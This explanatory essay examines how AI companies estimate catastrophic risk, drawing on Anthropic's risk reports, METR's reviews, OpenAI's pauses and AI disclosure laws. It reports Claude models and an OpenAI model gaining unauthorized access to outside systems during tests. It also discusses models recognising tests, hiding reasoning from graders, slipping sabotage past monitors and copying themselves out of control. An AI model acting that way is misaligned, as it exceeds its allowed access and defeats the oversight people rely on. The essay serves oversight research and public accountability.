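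The FAA handled the disagreement more openly than in 2018. The dissenting office put its case to the board, the board gave a reason for rejecting it, and auditors examined the decision before anyone had died. The FAA's process still lacked a requirement, which NASA has on paper, to set out both sides' positions together and send an unresolved dispute to someone more senior. The board that preferred the software fix also had the final say on directives, and it left some of the investigators' concerns unanswered.

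By January 2026, nobody had reported another activation. The FAA expected Boeing and the engine's maker, CFM International, to finish the software that year, but could not order airlines to install it before certifying it. Auditors warned that the work would grow as Boeing delivered more aircraft. According to FODNews, the FAA also had no formal cutoff after which a delay would make the board reconsider the takeoff procedure it had rejected.

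## How AI companies estimate the risks of their own models

AI companies rarely publish a probability that their models will cause a disaster. They usually rate the risk in words or announce whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The best-known percentages are individuals' personal estimates of the risk from AI as a whole.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated the risk from misalignment in its models as "low" in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. Roughly, a model is misaligned if its processing includes something that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical or clearly objectionable. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace a junior researcher. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an Axios conference in September 2025 that he saw a 25 percent chance of things going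 "really, really badly" with AI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical," in its *Preparedness Framework*.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" | Catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models | Models that existed by 15 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| "Critical" | A model becomes capable enough to need safeguards even during development | Any point in its development | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
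| "None of 16" | Opus 4.6, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher | Within three months | Anthropic staff |
| "25 percent" | AI goes "really, really badly" | None stated | Amodei |

The two estimates in the middle describe what a model can do. A capable model might never cause harm, so neither is an estimate of the risk itself.

### Why 25 percent and "low" don't conflict

Amodei's 25 percent and his company's "low" refer to different events, so they do not necessarily conflict. Amodei was talking about AI from every developer, including models not yet built, and "really, really badly" could cover misuse by people as well as misalignment. Anthropic was rating one kind of harm from a few of its own models.

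Suppose that five companies each publish two risk reports a year for ten years, and that each report covers a period with a 0.29 percent chance of catastrophe. Most people would call that low. Over the 100 reports, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1-(1-0.0029)^{100}\approx 0.25.$$

In practice the risk would not be spread so evenly, and Amodei presumably expects most of it to come from models more powerful than today's. But the example shows that every report's low risk rating could be correct even if the total risk were 25 percent.

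The leaders' figures are also a different kind of estimate, because nobody has published a calculation behind them. Amodei said in a 2023 interview that the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization might be 10 to 25 percent. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, gave a 20 percent chance of "annihilation" in 2025. Outsiders can learn from these figures how worried each speaker is, but they can't check the inputs or tell which safeguard would lower the estimate.

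### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic began with a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models the company had deployed by summer 2025, mainly Claude Opus 4. They concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model would take misaligned actions on its own that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

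For each way its model could cause harm, Anthropic assessed how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, from evidence about its goals and from the company's chances of catching the harmful behavior. The evidence was strong against schemes that would require a model to work reliably and unnoticed for a long time, but weaker against a single harmful act.

Anthropic published two reviews alongside the pilot, one by its own researchers Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and the other by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, but added that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. This possibility made METR slightly less confident, but METR still considered it unlikely, partly because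 Opus 4 was not very capable.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating, "very low but not negligible." In August it raised the rating to "low." By then it was assessing Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable unreleased model that it planned to use only inside the company.

Anthropic had also changed its definition of the event. Its report on Opus 4.6 included disasters that a model might cause through innocent mistakes in high-stakes work, but the August section on misalignment excluded such mistakes. The later rating was higher even though it covered fewer kinds of accident, so the change in definition can't explain the increase.

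### How Anthropic argued for "low"

Anthropic divided the risk into three parts: misalignment it knew about, unknown misalignment that was pervasive, and unknown misalignment that appeared only in certain contexts. Pervasive misalignment affects a model's behavior across a broad range of situations, so tests have a good chance of revealing it. For each part, Anthropic considered three factors:

$$\text{risk}=\sum_{i=1}^{3} P_i\times H_i\times U_i,$$

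where $P$ is the probability that the misalignment exists, $H$ is the harm to expect if it does, and $U$ is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The structure is close to the FAA's formula for fleet risk, but Anthropic filled it in with phrases such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely."

Probabilities expressed in words are hard to multiply and hard to combine as evidence. For example, Anthropic argued that severe, pervasive misalignment was "very unlikely" to have escaped notice, and gave four reasons. Its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each made this "unlikely." Its experiments with deliberately bad training and the way it had trained the current models each made it "somewhat unlikely."

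To see how much the combination matters, let "unlikely" mean odds of 1 to 4 and "somewhat unlikely" mean odds of 1 to 2, starting from even odds each time. If the four reasons are independent, the combined odds are

$$\frac14\times\frac12\times\frac12\times\frac14=\frac1{64},$$

or a probability of about 1.5 percent. If all four share the same weakness, together they may be no better than the best of them alone, which leaves the probability at 20 percent. Anthropic listed one possible shared weakness among its limitations, which is that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well because it knows it is in a test could mislead researchers about the current models and about earlier ones.

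Anthropic also relied heavily on a claim that its models probably lacked strong "covert capabilities," such as the ability to think through a plan without leaving any sign of it in their written reasoning. It acknowledged that several of its other claims would fail if this one did.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted most of Anthropic's conclusions about current models but not all of its arguments. Anthropic had listed eight routes to catastrophe, including a model that copied itself out of the company's control and one that secretly did poor work on safety research. Mowshowitz doubted that ruling out these eight could rule out the rest, since the developers had thought about those eight in particular. Anthropic had also asked Claude to review the assessment. Claude and Mowshowitz both raised the concern that a company that knows what it will measure may end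 up training its models to do well on it.

Anthropic's claims, taken at face value, implied that the risk was mostly "very low." Anthropic rated it "low" instead, because it was less certain than before that the argument was sound. This was sensible, because if an argument implies a risk of one in a million, the chance that the argument is wrong probably matters more than the estimated risk.

### METR's review

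In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic had the risk level right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

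METR accepted a low total for the formula because it judged $H$, the harm a misaligned model could do, to be low, whereas Anthropic also relied on low values for $P$ and $U$. Two analysts can agree on the total today and still expect very different risks from the next model. In the table, where all the numbers are invented, both analysts think safeguards would fail half the time.

| | Chance of misalignment | Chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe | Risk |
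|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst, current model | 1% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Second analyst, current model | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| First analyst, stronger model | 1% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Second analyst, stronger model | 20% | 40% | 4% |

Anthropic's position is closer to the first analyst's, and METR's to the second's. Both said "low", so a reader who saw only that word would miss the disagreement that matters most for later models.

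Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious criticism, because an estimate of "low" is no evidence of low risk if the method would have produced it even if the risk were high. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

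METR's review was fairly limited. Its reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their text or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR's conclusions did not change while Anthropic reviewed the text.

Some critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those companies' staff. Such ties would most likely make METR too lenient, which is a reason to discount its agreement that the risk was low but makes the criticisms in its reviews more credible.

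### Safeguards that failed unnoticed

METR's doubts about monitoring fit with several failures that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. On 30 July the company reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet.

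Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a fourth, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

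The final search was thorough and is fairly good evidence that there were not dozens more incidents. But Claim 5 in the August report was that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment, largely by detecting it. Mowshowitz pointed out that the company had not noticed these incidents until trouble at OpenAI prompted it to look.

The fourth incident also weakens an earlier reassurance. When METR (2026) agreed with the "very low" rating for Opus 4.6, it noted that it would have been less confident without several weeks of deployment free of major incidents. Nobody had found the January break-in by then, so METR could not have considered it. METR might not have counted it anyway, because it happened during testing rather than deployment.

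Anthropic also uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic reported this itself, which is to its credit, since outsiders would have had little chance of discovering it.

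### Five answers out of sixteen

Anthropic's surveys are the closest thing to a public record of what its staff think, as distinct from what the company concludes. In the system card released with Opus 4.6, the company reported that none of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could become a full replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

At first, three had said that such a replacement was probably possible within three months if the tools were powerful enough, and two had said it was possible already. Anthropic contacted all five, several of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could manage week-long tasks. According to Anthropic, each had either been thinking of a different or easier standard or, on reflection, thought the model less capable. It also expected such assessments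 to become "substantially more ambiguous".

Asking people to clarify inconsistent answers is reasonable, but Anthropic described asking only the five who had said yes. Anyone who had misread the question and wrongly said no would still have been counted as a no. The five also knew that their employer was asking them to reconsider an answer that could have complicated a release. Anthropic could have reduced both problems by having an outsider question all 16 respondents. It did publish the original answers, so readers can see that the number of yes answers fell from five to zero.

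METR (2026) criticized what appears to be the same survey when it reviewed the February risk report's section on automated research. It thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and pointed out that people often answer such questions inaccurately. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

METR agreed with the report that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by the fact that nobody had reported the model automating any important field since its release.

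### A factor of just under two

By August, Anthropic had replaced its question about junior researchers with a measure of how much AI was speeding up its work. It said publicly that AI had sped up the work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less sure in the private version of its report, where its central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

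In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold, which was apparently set at or near a twofold speedup. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two."

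Nobody can measure a speedup precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. The public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the most useful fact, that the company could not rule out the opposite answer.

METR had far more access this time than for its October review, and it could share its main conclusions freely. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up their own AI research, which is plausible. Because of the redactions, outsiders have to take METR's judgment largely on trust.

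Anthropic had revised the wording of this threshold in the same August report. Mowshowitz found the new wording acceptable but expected companies to adjust a threshold whenever a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. A company that does this may be right about the particular model, but it gives up the main advantage of a threshold, which is that the company chose it before knowing the consequences of crossing it.

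### Staff letters and the missing numbers

Employees have mostly voiced their disagreements in public letters. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using contracts that barred criticism, to set up anonymous ways to report concerns, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal acts, and most of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

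More than 1,100 people from AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on 28 July 2026 that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter challenged management less than the 2024 letter had. Amodei himself called for a slowdown in September, and *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked at a staff meeting about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Resignations and public warnings from former researchers had preceded that meeting.

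Neither letter gave a probability of catastrophe. No public document appears to show an AI company's staff and managers giving widely different probabilities for the same event, as Feynman found at NASA. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the 2024 letter after leaving OpenAI, told The New York Times that year that he saw a 70 percent chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. That is far above Amodei's 25 percent, but the two men worked at different companies and described different outcomes. OpenAI's leaders had published no figure of their own.

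The Opus 4.6 survey comes closest to the conflicting estimates in the Challenger and 737 MAX decisions. Five of the 16 employees surveyed initially disagreed with the company's conclusion on the same question. But they were giving yes-or-no answers about what the model could do, not estimating a risk, and Anthropic says they no longer disagreed when it asked them again.

The lack of a documented gap is weak evidence that no gap exists. Companies don't routinely publish their employees' forecasts, and Feynman found NASA's gap only because he had access to its engineers during the investigation of the Challenger accident, which killed seven people.

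### OpenAI's thresholds and pauses

Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The framework gives outsiders no clear way to learn when leaders have rejected the group's advice.

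On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. An unreleased model had also accessed outside systems during internal tests. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, while it strengthened its safeguards.

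In a second pause a month later, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. By November, when OpenAI described its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it was training such models without live internet access and could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also required a review before staff could start using a research model, and another before release.

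The company twice paused valuable work because containment had failed or might fail, but it does not appear to have published any estimate of how likely serious harm was. Without such an estimate, outsiders can't tell whether 12 days was too long or too short, or how much safer the new controls made the training.

OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough, already used in aviation and nuclear power. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors. The proposal would shift the burden of proof toward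 those who want to proceed, though how far it does so in practice depends on who judges the documents and whether that person can stop a run.

### What the law requires

| Jurisdiction | Duties to disclose AI risks | Protection for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|
| California | In force since January 2026 | Specific AI protections in force since January 2026 |
| New York | Due to take effect in January 2027 | General state law already in force |
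| European Union | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | EU protections have covered the AI Act since August 2026 |

California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to TensorFeed's summary. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any catastrophic risk assessments of models they use internally. They must report serious incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement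 or public safety agency, within 24 hours.

Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets and security, but they have to explain the redactions. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it doesn't require anyone to calculate a probability.

A company can choose which promises to make legally binding, because it writes the framework itself. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticized Anthropic for creating a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal use of its models. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI also keeps a separate legal document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it applies to internal models only in some cases, for risks that involve a model getting around human oversight.

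The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to estimate the probability and severity of each of these risks, but they can do so in words rather than numbers. Most of these assessments and reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. New York's RAISE Act will require companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

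California's AI whistleblower rules partly address the complaint in the 2024 letter. An employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. But these protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report violations of the law.

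## What the two cases suggest for AI risk estimates

Six failures in the Challenger and 737 MAX decisions could recur at AI companies. People compared figures for different events, accepted descriptions of risk in words instead of numbers, relied on one untested assumption and treated past success as proof of safety. Warnings did not reach the people with the power to act, and outside reviewers lacked the data to check the estimates. AI companies show signs of most of these failures, though there is little public evidence that estimates fail to reach their leaders.

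### The same incidents, different denominators

Anthropic found three break-ins by its models in its first search of transcripts, or one in 47,000, and four in its much larger final search, or one in 120 million. The second fraction is about 2,600 times smaller, mainly because 98 percent of the added material showed no sign of internet access. Anthropic did not publish either fraction as a rate, but anyone who wanted a reassuring number could use the one from the larger search.

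Statements by the same person can be just as hard to compare. A year after Amodei gave his 25 percent figure, the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked him whether AI could kill all humans. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the critic So8res (2026) writes that Amodei came closest to answering when he said the "chance that things go wrong" is "not all that high." Amodei may have changed his mind, meant a different event, or considered 25 percent "not all that high."

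AI companies also face a problem that NASA and the FAA did not. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August report covers both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, meaning the risk they add given that other companies' models exist. Suppose that ten companies offer models that are equally useful to terrorists, and that the yearly chance of a major attack is 1 in 1,000 with no such models and 1 in 100 with one or more. Each company can correctly report that its own model adds no risk, because the other nine would still be available. Yet together the companies have raised the risk tenfold, and none of their marginal estimates includes that increase.

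Defining the event precisely helps readers compare estimates, but the definition can exclude the accident that actually happens. Anthropic's August rating for misalignment excludes honest mistakes by a model. Mowshowitz objects that in the OpenAI failures that led up to a model's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, most of the harm was incidental. A company could be right that deliberate sabotage is unlikely and still suffer a disaster that its definition doesn't cover.

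### What nobody can dispute about "low"

Feynman could make management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 look absurd because it was a number, but nobody can do the same to an estimate of "low." *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) found in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that verbal limits, such as proceeding only if the risk seems low, appear to be very uncommon in regulation. Britain's nuclear regulator instead uses numerical limits. It treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A company could reasonably call any risk between those limits "low," even though they differ by a factor of 100.

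Readers who see only a one-word risk rating can also miss a drop in a company's confidence in it. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating of "low" for the risk from automated research but held it with noticeably less conviction than before.

But demanding numbers can produce bad ones. Lovingood first answered that he could not quantify the risk, which was a better answer than the 1 in 100,000 he gave when Feynman pressed him.

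### The dispute over putting numbers on AI risk

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers adopt a version of the method that NASA took up again after Challenger. An assessor lists what a system can do, what it knows and what it can reach, then traces how each of these could lead to harm in the wider world. The assessor estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, because there are no accident records to support a single figure. A workbook combines the results into a report card, with the evidence and assumptions written down. The paper says the method gained prominence during Apollo, but NASA discarded its Apollo study.

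Koessler and colleagues instead ask how much risk a company should accept. A company that releases a model might be accepting, say, a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that someone obtains a biological weapon, whether or not anyone has written that down. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for the company's staff to decide afterward that whatever risk they found is acceptable.

They don't want companies to decide on a release from such a limit alone, because they consider estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable." They want companies to use the limit to work out which capabilities would make a model too dangerous, and then base decisions mainly on those capabilities, which are easier to test. They also warn that a limit gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. The FAA's experience with MCAS suggests that even when nobody is cheating, people can mistake a risk for a safe one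 because a shaky estimate puts it just under the limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject such numbers as a basis for government action. Their targets are estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, and that all of them fail here:

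- **Past cases.** Insurers can predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers. Human extinction caused by AI has no reference class.
- **Theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and how governments will respond to it.
- **Judgment.** In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38 percent. An AI expert at the 75th percentile and a forecaster at the 25th differed by at least a factor of 100, after months of trying to persuade each other.

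Track records can't show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse than a perfect one. But a single disaster can expose an estimate that is far too low, as Challenger did with NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field and make forecasts about it.

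The lack of a failure record is the main reason to expect AI risk estimates to be worse than those for rockets and aircraft. Ullian could count failures in thousands of launches, and even the FAA had data from two flights on which MCAS misfired. AI companies have no comparable record, because misaligned AI has not caused a catastrophe. NASA could partly make up for a short flight history by combining data on the shuttle's parts, but Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates. They compare estimating its risk to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Unlike a mechanical part, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

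Companies can still count events that fall short of catastrophe, such as misbehavior in tests or sabotage that a monitoring system misses. Analysts could similarly use the shuttle's near misses to estimate its risk before it had lost a crew. These counts work best for estimating the middle of a chain of events. Companies still have to rely largely on judgment to estimate whether a model would ever try to cause serious harm, and whether an attempt that nobody stopped would end in catastrophe.

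The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies with their own decisions, and Koessler and colleagues accept that the estimates are poor. But an estimate made for a company's own decisions can soon become evidence in a policy debate, because California now requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

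By 2026, part of the argument had moved from probabilities to evidence. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, agrees that nobody has a settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on that risk even over the next few months. Cotra proposes that companies and outside investigators publish much more of what they know. This doesn't directly answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, but it would give both sides better evidence to argue from. The broad bands that Wisakanto and colleagues propose answer part of the objection, because a wide band shows how little the assessor knows, but they don't supply the missing reference class.

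The remaining disagreement is about who has to prove what. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts anyone, so weak estimates count against restrictions. That principle doesn't help a company that wants to release a model, because the company is imposing a risk on others. If the estimates are too weak to show that the risk is 10 percent, they are also too weak to show that it is as low as one in a million.

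### An assumption with an expiry date

METR relied on the limits of Anthropic's models much as the FAA relied on pilots. METR's assumption has better support than the FAA's, because researchers with access to a model can test what it can do, whereas the FAA had apparently never measured how ordinary crews coped with MCAS. But METR's assumption is likely to become less true with time. Pilots were about as capable in March 2019 as in December 2018, while AI companies work hard to make each model more capable than the last.

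The tests are also becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based tests have saturated, meaning models score too high for the tests to distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. Anthropic also lists the possibility that relevant abilities will change suddenly as models grow. A company in that position could keep calling its models too limited for some time after that stopped being true.

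Anthropic's claim that its models probably can't scheme in secret has a further weakness because it relies on the models' poor performance in tests of such abilities. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that a model with strong secret abilities might also be able to recognize a test. Another problem he lists, which Anthropic disclosed, is that it exposed its models' written reasoning to a good deal of grading during training. Such grading might teach a model to stop writing down objectionable thoughts that it still has.

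The important questions about a safety argument are whether anyone has recently tested the assumption it depends on, and whether anyone would notice when that assumption stopped being true. Every safety argument depends on some assumption, so it isn't a serious criticism of Anthropic or METR that theirs do.

### A hypothetical release

Two teams at an imaginary company estimate the chance that a new model, acting on its own, will cause a catastrophe within six months of release. Each team multiplies three probabilities. The company has decided in advance to accept a risk of at most 1 in 10,000.

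| Step | Team A | Team B | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model attempts serious sabotage | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | Both teams' judgment, from tests of earlier models |
| Monitoring fails to stop the attempt | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2 | A: staff planted 200 fake attempts and monitoring missed one. B: the new model would hide its actions better than staff did |
| The attempt then causes a catastrophe | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | Both teams' judgment, with no test |
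| Overall risk | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2,000 | Product of the three steps |

Both teams might sign a report that rated the risk "low." If the report gave a single number instead, that number would depend on how its author combined the two estimates. The ordinary average is about 1 in 4,000, which is over the limit. The geometric mean, which people often use for figures that differ by large factors, is 1 in 20,000, which is under it. Neither number would show that one team thinks the release is well within the limit and the other thinks it is five times over.

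To show a later reader the disagreement, the company's record of the decision would need everything in the table, including the basis for each figure. It would also need the event and period, the limit, the name of the person who decided, and their reason for preferring one team's figure. The most useful addition would be a test result that both teams agree in advance would change their minds.

Here the test is fairly easy to run, because the teams disagree only about monitoring. They could instruct the new model to try to slip harmless acts of sabotage past the monitoring system and count how many get through. Out of 40 attempts, most likely none would get through if Team A is right, and about 20 would if Team B is right.

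Suppose that monitoring misses two. The best estimate of its failure rate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.6 to 17 percent. Both teams were probably wrong. Multiplying by the two agreed steps gives

$$\frac{1}{20}\times 0.05\times\frac{1}{50}=\frac{1}{20{,}000},$$

with a range from about 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 6,000. The limit of 1 in 10,000 lies inside that range, so the company still can't be confident that the release meets it. If the teams ran 400 attempts and monitoring missed 20, the interval would shrink to between 3 and 8 percent, and the whole range would fall below the limit.

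Even then, the estimate's accuracy would depend on the two steps that nobody disputed. Both teams guessed that one in 50 attempts that got through would cause a catastrophe, much as the FAA guessed that crews would fail once in 100 times. If the true figure is one in five, the risk is ten times higher than estimated, and testing the monitoring system would not reveal the error. A model might also hold back when staff ask it to attempt sabotage, so a bad result from this test is more trustworthy than a good one.

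### What a safe record can rule out

The shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger's last launch were weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 100. AI companies have even less to go on. If a company has released 20 models without a catastrophe, it can rule out a risk above about 14 percent per model with 95 percent confidence, because

$$(1-0.14)^{20}\approx 0.05.$$

Ruling out a risk above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 safe releases. Both calculations assume that the next model resembles the earlier ones, which is their most doubtful assumption.

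In its August argument, Anthropic cited experience with earlier models, which included the January break-in. Its first search missed that incident, partly because the company used a faster method to disclose the other incidents quickly. The final count of four also leaves out an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic planned to assess that one separately.

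An organization can also make its record look clean by how it classifies its findings, as Marshall did with O-ring erosion. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic described its models' break-ins as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had put the models online, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this description, according to a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reprints, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached real systems, but it doesn't settle whether Claude should have realized they were real and stopped.

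The safe record is still some evidence. People use these models constantly, so a fault that appeared in one conversation in a million would soon be noticed. For common kinds of misbehavior, AI companies have far more evidence than NASA had about the shuttle. The record is much weaker evidence about a model that would misbehave only when it had a great deal to gain, because hardly any ordinary conversations give it that opportunity. Such a model is one of the possibilities that worries Mowshowitz.

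### From the estimate to the decision

The warning about the O-rings never reached Moore and Aldrich, but there is no public evidence of a warning failing to reach an AI company's leaders in the same way. Anthropic publishes its ratings, so its leaders almost certainly know about them, and OpenAI's leaders have paused training twice. This kind of failure may be less likely at a company whose chief executive talks publicly about catastrophic risk.

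In the clearest known lapse, the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters, nobody had even noticed a problem to report, so a better way of reporting problems to senior leaders would have made no difference.

A published rating may also not be the estimate that leaders had when they made their decision. Anthropic's August report covered models it had already built, some of which were already in use. An outsider who wants to know what the company's leaders believed when they approved a model would need a record from that day.

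Another question is what a bad estimate would oblige an AI company to do. The FAA's guidelines required a correction once the lifetime risk was high enough. Calvin complains that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei's defense was again flexibility. He has a point, since a rigid rule can force a company to stop over a harmless technicality. But a leader who keeps full discretion can override an alarming estimate without breaking any promise.

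Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of the risk report. Mowshowitz writes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and thinks it should at least do so next time.

### What outside reviewers can see

METR has seen more of Anthropic's analysis than the FAA showed the National Academies, and saw it before any disaster. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to their more limited October review before Anthropic announced broader access for evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

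Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and even with access to it, researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. The redactions therefore hide evidence about which competent people might disagree.

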